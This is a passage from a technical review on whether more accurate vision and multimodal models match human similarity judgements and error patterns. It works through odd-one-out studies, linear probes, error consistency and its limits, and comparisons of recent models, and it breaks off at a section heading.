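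More accurate models may judge similarity less like people because a good classifier has to ignore distortions. A blurred dog is still a dog. To test this, the researchers measured how much further a network places the patch that people found less similar than the one they found more similar. In ResNet-200, this margin stayed fairly constant during training while the score fell. However, the margin measures how strongly a network reacts to distortions overall, so it could stay constant even if the network reacted less to blur than people do and more to noise.

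Part of the gap comes from how strongly the networks weight their features. When Kumar and colleagues fitted extra weights to the human judgements, ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. The remaining lead suggests the deeper network had also lost some of the information that people use, or had stored it in a form reweighting could not recover.

### Picking the odd one out

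Most research on conceptual similarity uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In 2020, Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 online workers, who looked at three of these photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The dataset has since grown to 4.7 million judgments.

Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a triplet of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree when the triplet is a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure how much people disagree, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that even a perfect model could match a person's answer only 67.22% of the time.

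Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran the same task on more than 70 networks. They took each network's representation of the three photographs, usually from one of its last layers, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if two patterns of activity have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

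Take the strawberry, the banana and the fire engine again, and a network with only two units. One responds to red and the other to food:

| Image | Red unit | Food unit |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 3 | 1 |
| Banana | 0 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 3 | 0 |

The cosine is 0.95 for the strawberry and the fire engine, 0.32 for the strawberry and the banana, and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The first pair is the closest, so the network picks the banana as the odd one out, whereas most people would probably pick the fire engine. The network has a unit for food, but the red unit is so much more active that it determines the answer.

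### Accuracy matters little, training matters a lot

Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. To test whether the task itself caused this, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the labels of another image collection to build 50,000 triplets, each with two pictures from one broad category and one from another. On these, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. More accurate classifiers thus tended to be better at finding the odd one out when category labels defined the answer, but not when human judgement did.

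The number of parameters made no difference either, and networks with different architectures but the same training method scored about the same. The training objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to improve, had a clear effect. So did the training data, although this became consistent only after a correction that the next part of this section explains. A few of the networks show the pattern:

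| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 (SwAV) | ImageNet without labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
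| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

SimCLR and SwAV are self-supervised methods that compare crops of the same photograph. SimCLR also trains the network to give crops of different photographs dissimilar representations, which SwAV does not do. SwAV produces the better classifier, but its similarity judgments match people's less closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same pattern in other self-supervised networks and concluded that learning what an image does not resemble helps a network judge similarity as people do.

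Small changes to training can also affect how well a model matches human similarity judgments. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a network to give a little probability to every wrong class instead of none. It raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6% but lowered its odd-one-out accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%. A plausible reason is that label smoothing treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, so for a photograph of a dog, "wolf" counts the same as "lorry".

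In two further datasets, 20 people arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Here too, accuracy and size did not help models match people's judgments, but the objective and the training data did.

### How much a linear probe recovers

The two-unit network above has enough information to match people's similarity judgments but weights it badly. To see how often this happens, researchers fit a linear transformation, called a linear probe, on top of a network while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The probe can strengthen, weaken or mix the network's units but cannot add information.

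Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the probe W to people's odd-one-out answers. The similarity of images i and j becomes S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j), where x_i is the network's representation of image i. The probability that people find a and b the most similar pair of the triplet a, b and c is then

p = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

The fitting procedure finds the W that makes people's answers most probable, with a penalty on large weights. In the example, a probe might multiply the red unit by 0.1 and leave the food unit alone. The similarity is then 1 for the strawberry and the banana, 0.09 for the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The formula gives the fruit pair a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.09 + 1), or 56%, so the network's odd one out is now the fire engine.

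The researchers fitted each probe on triplets from two thirds of the objects and tested it on triplets from the remaining third, so a probe could not succeed by memorising objects. Nearly every network improved. Networks trained only on ImageNet reached 48% to 57%, and the image-text models and ViT-G/14 reached about 60% to 61.5%. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy remained weak, at 0.222.

Among the ten image-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with people before the probe and very slightly more after it. This suggests that the more accurate models still had the information people use but gave it less weight. The positive trend may mean little, though, because the ten models' probed scores all lie within about 1.3 points of each other.

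The image-text models scored almost the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the remaining gap. There is still a gap because VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to people's answers, reaches 64%. VICE can't process images and works only for objects in its training triplets, but its score shows that people's answers contain more regularity than the networks capture.

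Among networks trained only on ImageNet, higher accuracy sometimes came with lower agreement even after the probe. One version of ResNet-152 has an ImageNet accuracy of 79.3% and a probed score of 56.0%, while a version from another source has an accuracy of 82.3% and a probed score of 50.7%. Since the architecture is the same, the difference must come from training. The two ResNet-50s from the same sources differ in the same direction. A similar effect might explain a decline in IT prediction. But two pairs of networks are limited evidence, and agreement did not fall as accuracy rose from 77.7% to 84.1% across the eight sizes of EfficientNet.

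### Some concepts are easier to recover than others

VICE infers 45 dimensions from people's answers, such as how animal-like an object is or how much it has to do with sport, and describes each object by its values on them. Muttenthaler and colleagues used these dimensions to sort the triplets by the concept that made two of the objects seem alike. They kept only triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a network could in principle score 100%.

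Networks represented food and animals well but did worse on sports-related and royal objects. This was especially true of ImageNet-trained networks, while image-text models and ViT-G/14 did much better on sport. Before the probe, the networks' ranking varied by concept. On vehicles, for instance, image-text models were among the worst, and ResNets trained with one particular objective did best. An average odd-one-out score can therefore hide large differences between concepts, and two networks with the same average may agree with people on different concepts.

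### Training networks on similarity judgements

If the trouble is that ordinary training never rewards humanlike similarity, then rewarding it should help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried this with a method called AligNet. Human judgements are too expensive to collect by the million, so they used one network to imitate people and produce training data for others:

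1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS judgements. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They used the transformed model to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters and made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each triplet, they used the same model to estimate how likely people would be to choose each photograph.
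4. They then trained other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

A new dataset called Levels, collected to test the results, contains odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Some of its triplets show three different kinds of thing, others show three examples of the same category, and others show two of one category and one of another. On triplets of different kinds of thing, people agreed 61.9% of the time with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

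| Network | THINGS, before | THINGS, after | Different kinds of thing, before | Different kinds of thing, after | Two of one category, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3% | 59.4% | 40.1% | 67.1% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B | 34.9% | 60.5% | 36.1% | 67.7% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | 34.8% | 60.8% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 93.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2% | 62.5% | 46.9% | 68.5% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.2% | 62.1% | 57.4% | 68.6% | 89.7% |

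Of the networks without AligNet training, ViT-L, which learned from ImageNet labels, was the best at spotting which of three photographs came from another category. But when all three showed different kinds of thing, it was barely better than guessing. Training on labels had taught it to separate categories, but very little about which categories resemble each other. ViT-B had a similar problem and placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After AligNet training, it placed lizards near other animals.

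The networks in the first three rows all learned from ImageNet labels, and the smallest agreed with people best on THINGS and on most of the other similarity data. After AligNet training, the larger two did as well as the smallest or better. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and the 2022 comparison showed no effect of size across a wider range of networks. Still, it seems that a larger network's raw similarities can be less humanlike even though the network is no harder to train to match people's judgments.

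Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network with the majority answer, while the human figure of 61.9% is how often a single person agrees with the majority. Single people are less consistent than the majority, so scores above 61.9% do not mean that the networks judge similarity better than people do.

The human judgements account for about half of ViT-B's gain and all of DINOv2's. When the team skipped the first step and trained ViT-B to copy the unmodified SigLIP, its THINGS score rose from 34.9% to 47.5%. Copying the human-adjusted SigLIP instead raised it to 60.5%. For DINOv2, copying the unmodified SigLIP lowered the score slightly.

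The networks' uncertainty also became more humanlike. Before AligNet training, it had almost no correlation with how long people took to answer triplets of different kinds of thing. Afterwards, the correlation was about 0.5. As with the neural harmonizer, becoming more humanlike did not make the networks less useful. In 32 of 40 tests, they classified images more accurately from a single example of each class, and all of them made fewer errors on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people don't.

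There is less evidence about multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in text. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two of Google's, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. Both did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models before AligNet training, and clearly worse than the same vision models after it. The Gemini models are far more capable in general than a ViT trained on ImageNet, so these results are some evidence that general capability alone does not produce humanlike similarity judgements. But newer models have replaced both, and two models are too few to show whether agreement with people rises or falls as such systems improve.

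### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Much of the evidence on concepts depends on linear probes, and a probe can be very flexible. For a network whose last layer has 768 units, the probe's matrix W has 589,824 weights, more than the roughly 433,000 triplets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to fit each probe in 2022. The penalty on large weights and the tests on new objects guard against memorisation, but two different networks could still become almost the same once each has its own probe.

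Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how reliably fitted probes identify the network that produced a set of similarity judgements. They fitted probes for 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgements and adjusted each one so that its answers were as variable as people's. They then drew artificial answers from one network's predictions, as if it were the human population, fitted new probes for all 20 networks to those answers, and checked which network predicted new artificial answers best. A reliable method should pick the network that produced the answers.

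The method often failed to identify the network that had produced the answers. With a few thousand triplets, it found the right network less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it was right less than 80% of the time. Random choice would be right 5% of the time, so the method did better than chance, but its errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first when another network had produced the answers.

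Avitan and Golan checked whether networks with more units had an advantage by cutting every network down to 500 features, but the results did not improve. The right network was hardest to identify when the probe had to change its similarities a lot to fit human answers. EfficientNet-B7, for example, starts with similarities far from people's, and its probe changed them so much that other networks often predicted its answers better than it did. Using a less flexible probe, or none, made the right network easier to identify but the predictions less accurate.

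These results weaken the case for ranking networks by their probed scores, particularly the best ones. Under the most flexible probe, several of the 20 networks came close to the human ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others. The differences of a point or so among image-text models in the 2022 comparison therefore don't show which is most humanlike. Even the type of training was hard to identify. In Avitan and Golan's test, the best-fitting network had the right kind of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) 73.7% of the time.

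The simulations were also easier than a real experiment in one respect, because the right model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment it never is, since no candidate is a human brain. Avitan and Golan studied only the THINGS task and warn that the problem could be larger or smaller for neural data. Similar results there would not be surprising, given the ties among the best models in Höfling and colleagues' fMRI comparison.

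### A fall in one case, a dependence on training in the other

Above an accuracy of roughly 20% to 40%, more accurate models agree less with people about how similar things look. The drop is consistent but is only a couple of points, on a scale where the meaningful differences all fall within ten points. In the one comparison where Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of reweighting the features, it removed about half of the drop.

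For concepts, a network's agreement with people depends on its training and hardly at all on its accuracy. Avitan and Golan's results do not overturn this, because the link with accuracy is weak both with and without a probe. They do make the advantage of image-text models less certain, since that advantage is consistent only with a probe. If agreement plateaus, it does so at the 60% to 61.5% that networks trained on huge collections reach with a probe. AligNet scores only slightly higher, up to 62.5% on THINGS. All of these scores are below VICE's 64%, so either the networks lack some of what people use to compare objects or 1,854 photographs are too few for the networks to learn it.

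## Do more accurate models make less humanlike mistakes?

Similarity judgements have no correct answer, so a model can match people's judgements at any level of accuracy. But a model that names more images correctly makes fewer mistakes that could match people's. If more accurate models agree less with people about which images are hard, they may be recognising objects differently from people, or they may just be making fewer errors.

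### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared mistakes using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree. Suppose two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ name the same images, and c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, this share would be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

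Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the room above it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the earlier example, where a person and a network are each 80% accurate, c_exp is 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the images, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different images.

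The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person labels a blurry cat a dog and a network labels it an aeroplane, that counts as agreement. Two observers can also fail on the same images for different reasons, so Geirhos and colleagues treat a high κ as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that they use the same strategy.

### How accuracy limits the score

The formula corrects for chance agreement, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high κ can go. Suppose a person names 75 of 100 images correctly. A model that also names 75 correctly could fail on the same 25 images, which gives a κ of 1. A model that names 95 correctly makes five errors. At best, all five fall among the person's 25, so the two agree on 80 images. They would agree on 72.5 by chance, so κ is at most (80 − 72.5) / (100 − 72.5), or about 0.27.

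| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person at 75% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.58 |
| 65% | 0.76 |
| 75% | 1 |
| 85% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

The maximum possible κ rises with the model's accuracy until it matches the person's, then falls. Error consistency could therefore rise and then fall across a series of increasingly accurate models even if they all recognised objects in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues published upper bounds for κ, but these depend only on c_exp and equal 1 whenever c_exp is above 0.5. Calculating the limit in the table requires both the model's accuracy and the person's.

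This arithmetic can't explain every low score. At 85% accuracy, a κ of 0.1 is far below the maximum of 0.69, so the model must be misclassifying largely different images from the person.

### Near-chance agreement in 2020, and a narrower gap in 2021

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images were ordinary photographs, line drawings, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

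On the cue-conflict images, people had an average κ of 0.331 with each other. ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, from 2012, had 0.080. CORnet-S, the recurrent network with the best Brain-Score of its time, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Although it seemed the most brainlike, its mistakes were much more similar to a standard network's than to people's.

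More accurate networks did not consistently make less humanlike mistakes. Error consistency with people was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy on the cue-conflict images and line drawings. As accuracy increased, error consistency rose on silhouettes and fell on ordinary photographs.

Both trends may partly result from how κ is calculated. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%, and two observers with those accuracies can reach a κ of at most 0.56. That maximum rose as networks approached human accuracy. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were each right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. A person at 96% and a model at 99% can reach a κ of at most 0.39. The human data for these photographs also came from only two people.

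In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues introduced a broader benchmark, model-vs-human, and found that models trained on hundreds of millions of images had narrowed the gap with people. Twelve of its 17 experiments distort photographs to varying degrees, for example with noise or reduced contrast, and the other five use sketches, silhouettes and similar images. Researchers score each model on its accuracy, its error consistency with people, and its shape bias.

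### Shape, texture and very large models

Shape bias is measured on the cue-conflict images. If an image has the outline of a cat and the texture of a clock, a model can answer "cat", "clock" or something else. Researchers discard the answers that match neither and calculate the share of the rest that match the shape. People score 0.96. The score doesn't reflect accuracy, so a model that chose the shape on 60 images, the texture on 40 and something unrelated on 1,100 would score 0.6.

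*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares several large models on the benchmark. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 is an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. Imagen is a text-to-image generator that other researchers turned into a classifier. The last two rows show the same OpenCLIP model's results on altered images.

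| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

ViT-22B has a much more humanlike shape bias than OpenCLIP, but its error consistency is slightly lower. So a model can rely on shape, as people do, without failing on the same images. ViT-22B's higher accuracy lowers its maximum κ, but two observers with accuracies of 72% and 80% could still reach about 0.78, so this limit probably explains little of the gap between 0.26 and 0.43.

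Scale seems to have improved some measures of humanlike mistakes more than others. Shape bias reached nearly human levels in the largest vision transformer, and Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score also kept rising with computation. Error consistency improved when training sets grew from ImageNet to web-sized collections, but it was no higher in ViT-22B than in OpenCLIP. Since these two models differ in training data and method as well as size, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

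### Blurring the test images

Imagen's lead in error consistency suggested that learning to generate images makes a model more humanlike. Wolff and colleagues noticed that the lead might have a simpler cause, since Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels and so loses fine detail. When they shrank the test images to that size and enlarged them again, OpenCLIP's error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35 without retraining. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37 and brought shape bias to 0.96, the human value. Almost all the other models they tested, including ResNets and ordinary vision transformers, also became more humanlike with some blur.

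The blurred model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as human accuracy, and matching accuracy raises the maximum κ. But the drop in accuracy alone would not have raised κ. If the 95% accurate model in the earlier example made random errors on images it had classified correctly until its accuracy fell to 75%, its κ would fall from its maximum of 0.27 to about 0.16, because most of the new errors would be on images that the person got right. For κ to rise, the errors caused by blurring must have been mainly on images that people also found hard. Removing coarse detail instead of fine detail also lowered accuracy, but error consistency was low.

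Wolff and colleagues explain the effect by the limits of human eyesight. People are less sensitive to fine patterns than to coarser ones, especially when they see an image only briefly. The best blur closely matched human sensitivity at a viewing time of 200 milliseconds, and filtering the images with the measured human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365. On this account, some of the earlier gap arose because the networks saw every pixel, while people had only 200 milliseconds and could not make out the finest detail.

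The evidence is strong that fine detail matters, but the exact scores are probably too high, because the team chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself. They also trained a custom filter to maximise error consistency. The filter scored 0.38, but they trained it on all the benchmark's images, leaving none for testing.

They also calculated the highest error consistency a model could achieve on the benchmark at each level of accuracy. At a given accuracy, the ideal model is right on the images that most people get right and wrong on the others. Its error consistency peaks at 0.674, when its accuracy is 67%, and falls towards 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. The peak is higher than the 0.43 that people reach with each other because a consensus predicts individuals better than individuals predict one another. No current model is close to this curve, so models could still become both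 more accurate and more humanlike.

A model that used the same features as people but never lapsed would be more accurate than they are, because people make some mistakes when they blink, lose attention or press the wrong key. Its κ would still be below 1. Superhuman accuracy therefore doesn't require features that people don't use, although Wolff and colleagues think it does and conclude that the trade-off is not just arithmetic. To show that better models use other features, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on how many errors each side makes.

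### Mild and strong distortions

Averaging over all the distortions can hide differences between easy and hard images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the model-vs-human images by how hard they are for people. The images covered 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength. For each condition, they converted accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. They then subtracted the average for undistorted images and divided by the standard deviation between people on those undistorted images.

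For example, if people name 95% of undistorted images correctly and 80% of blurred ones, the converted values are 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the score for the blurred images is −3.1. If a noisy set and a blurred set have the same score, they are about equally hard for people, even if they look very different.

The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues describe as close to undistorted, mildly distorted, strongly distorted and unrecognisable. They excluded the last group, where people were only guessing, because agreement between two guessers is not evidence of how either one sees.

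They then compared models with people on the mild and strong distortions. Besides error consistency, they measured how often a model and a person who both got an image wrong gave the same wrong answer. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. Image-text models did well on both groups of distortions. Convolutional networks were more humanlike than vision transformers on mild distortions, but less so on strong ones, where their error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and some kinds of noise. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

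The vision transformers were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on undistorted images but agreed less with people on mildly distorted ones, so they seem to combine better recognition with less humanlike errors. The arithmetic limit might explain part of this lower agreement. People make few mistakes on mildly distorted images, and a model that makes even fewer has a low maximum κ. Dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for this, because that agreement does not depend on the model's accuracy. The second measure avoids the problem by using only images that both the person and the model got wrong, but there are few of those when the distortions are mild.

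The two measures can also give different results on the same images. When contrast was low, people agreed strongly about which images were too hard to recognise but gave different wrong answers, so error consistency alone would overstate how alike they were.

### Generative and discriminative training

The blurring result removes one reason to think that generating images makes a model humanlike, but the training goal could still matter, because Imagen and OpenCLIP also differ in architecture and training data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varies only the training goal, using a kind of network that can both classify images and estimate how probable they are.

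The network gives each image x a score f(x, y) for every class y. As in an ordinary classifier, the probability of class y is exp(f(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(f) over all classes. That sum also estimates the probability of the image itself, up to a constant factor. Suppose one image has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes and another has 5, 4 and 3. Both get class probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, but the estimated probability of the second image is about 20 times as high.

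A number α sets the balance between two training goals. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify images (discriminative training), and at α = 1 it learns only which images are probable (generative training). The researchers trained 11 networks across this range and scored them on six comparisons with people.

Error consistency was highest for mixtures near the middle of the range, although even the best mixture scored below the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Another test used small photographs that many people had labelled, with some disagreement, and measured how well each network's class probabilities matched the spread of human answers. The match was best at α = 0.8. Shape bias rose steadily as training became more generative and came close to 0.7, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50. Local texture is often enough to classify an image, but representing shape is more useful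 for learning which whole images are probable.

The paper concludes that a balance of the two goals best matches human vision, because neither extreme scored best on any of the six comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of the 11 networks were mixtures. If α made no difference, a mixture would still come out best on one comparison about 82% of the time, and on all six about 30% of the time. The best networks also clustered near the middle, which is more convincing. But the steady rise in shape bias doesn't fit the idea of a balance very well, since the classification task gives no reliable shape score for a purely generative network.

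The study shows that the training goal can change a model's mistakes without any change in scale. Because these networks had the same size and training data, it doesn't test whether better models become less humanlike.

### Adversarial robustness and human categories

Adversarial training improved agreement with people in both brain prediction and feature importance maps. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks also draw the boundaries between categories where people do, using images designed to make two robust networks disagree.

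The researchers gave two networks different target classes, for example "lion" and "golden retriever". A search algorithm then adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently classified the image as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. They did this for all six pairs of four robust networks (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and 56 ordered pairs of classes, making three images for each combination, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between its two target classes.

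Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to mislead it. The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people agreed on.

The average over the four networks had to be near 50%, because the two networks gave opposite answers to every image and each person's choice therefore matched exactly one of them. One network could still have matched people's choices well while the others matched them badly. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged as one of the networks did, that network matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. In the real data no network stood out, so none of the four was clearly closer to human categories than the others.

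Seventeen other robust networks that played no part in making the images provide a better test of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The images may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers chose them to divide robust networks, not people. Ordinary photographs would probably produce more agreement.

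Across the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with the number of parameters, accuracy on ordinary images or resistance to attack (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). A sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation, but there is no sign that larger or more accurate robust networks categorize images more like people do.

### Silhouettes and frontier multimodal models

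Most of the evidence so far concerns vision-only models or models that match images with captions. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) also tested multimodal language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 to 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to 3.5. They used 80 of the silhouettes from Geirhos's experiments, along with the answers of the ten people who originally saw them. Each model sorted each black shape into one of 16 categories. The 45 models included 15 vision and image-text networks, seven open multimodal models and 23 closed ones, whose makers don't release their weights.

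The researchers compared each model with the ten people as a group, using the share of people who named each silhouette correctly. People were right 71.9% of the time, and the average error consistency (κ) between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four reached the human level of error consistency: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493).

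The title overstates the results. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make more humanlike mistakes. This is partly because the least accurate models were also the least humanlike. Among the 34 models above human accuracy, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is almost exactly zero, which indicates a plateau at most.

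Accuracy limits κ, although Athreya and Malladi also argue that it doesn't, and that a gap between the two therefore can't be an artefact of measurement. They derive their claim from an equivalent formula, in which κ is twice the covariance between the model's correct answers and people's, divided by 1 − c_exp. But if a model is always right, its correctness doesn't vary, so its covariance with people is zero. Within the range of accuracies in this study, the limit is fairly loose.

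The limit that accuracy puts on κ is tight enough to affect some comparisons. SigLIP, an image-text model, was 83.8% accurate with a κ of 0.365, while CLIP was 75.0% accurate with a κ of 0.453. Athreya and Malladi cite the two as evidence that a model can be more accurate without making more humanlike errors. Compared with a single person at 71.9% accuracy, SigLIP could reach a κ of at most 0.66 and CLIP 0.92. SigLIP therefore reached 55% of its maximum and CLIP 49%, which reverses their order. This correction is rough, because the study scored models against ten people at once, but it shows that the difference in accuracy could explain the difference in κ between these two models.

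The closed models did better as a group. The medians below are calculated from the scores of the individual models.

| Group | Models | Median accuracy | Median κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and image-text networks | 15 | 73.8% | 0.30 |
| Open multimodal models | 7 | 72.2% | 0.35 |
| Closed multimodal models | 23 | 81.2% | 0.44 |

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected each group's answers. The multimodal models replied in words. For the other networks, the researchers compared the network's representation of each silhouette with its average representation of each class, calculated from a separate set of silhouettes, and counted the most similar class as the answer.

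The most humanlike models reproduced people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer for 77.5% of the silhouettes and people's most common answer for 81.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate, at 82.5%, but gave people's most common answer for only 71.3%. Some of its extra correct answers were therefore on silhouettes that most people misread.

Newer models were not consistently more or less humanlike than older ones. κ rose from 0.372 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.478 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.470 in GPT-5 to 0.510 in GPT-5.5. It fell from 0.589 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.329 in Opus 4.7, then rose to 0.389 in Opus 4.8. With only 80 silhouettes, some of these differences are probably noise. The makers don't disclose the models' sizes, so we can't tell how scale affects these results. But at least on silhouettes, a highly capable model can be more accurate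 than people and as consistent with them as they are with each other.

This did not carry over to the study's other tests. On odd-one-out judgements of object photographs, GPT-5.5 did best, matching people's most common choice 56.2% of the time, and ten of the 23 closed models beat the best vision or image-text network. But Claude Opus 4.6, which made the most humanlike mistakes on silhouettes, matched people only 40.4% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that always picked the first photograph.

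## Can models converge with each other while moving away from people?

The comparisons so far have been between individual models and people or monkeys. Other researchers compare models with each other and report that they become more alike as they improve. If human vision is part of the same convergence, better models should also become more humanlike, which is hard to reconcile with a decline in their similarity to people. But models can become more alike without becoming more like people, so it matters what they come to share.

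### A shared model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways, and even on different kinds of data, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a strawberry and the sentence "a ripe strawberry in a bowl" are both partial records of the same scene. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Training data are like these shadows. A network that learns enough from any large set of them should recover something about the objects, so different networks should end up with similar representations.

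Two networks have different units, so their activity can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compare which images each network treats as similar. Their measure, mutual nearest neighbours, works like this:

1. Feed the same 1,000 images to both networks and record each network's representation of every image.
2. For one image, list the ten images whose representations are closest to its own in the first network.
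3. Make the same list for the second network.
4. Count the images that appear on both lists and divide by ten.
5. Repeat for every image and take the average.

If the two networks' lists of ten for a strawberry share only a raspberry, a cherry and a tomato, the strawberry's score is 0.3. Identical networks would average 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01, because two random lists of ten from 999 images rarely overlap.

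The measure ignores the order within each list and the actual distances. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), showed only a very weak trend. CKA compares the similarities of all pairs of images, including unrelated ones, and they argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

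### Strong vision models resemble each other

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues measured how many of 19 varied classification tasks each of 78 vision models could solve with a simple classifier on top of its frozen representation. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured how similar the representations were within each group. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

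The choice of models may partly explain this. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets that learned by comparing crops of photographs or synthetic images, and nearly all of them trained on different image collections. The weak models were probably mostly those trained on unusual synthetic images, each on a different kind, while the strong ones were trained on natural photographs. If so, the strong models would resemble each other partly because their training images were similar.

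The experiment also measures competence across many tasks rather than ImageNet accuracy. It compares models of low and high competence, whereas the reported declines in human alignment mostly occur among networks that are all good classifiers.

### Pictures and captions

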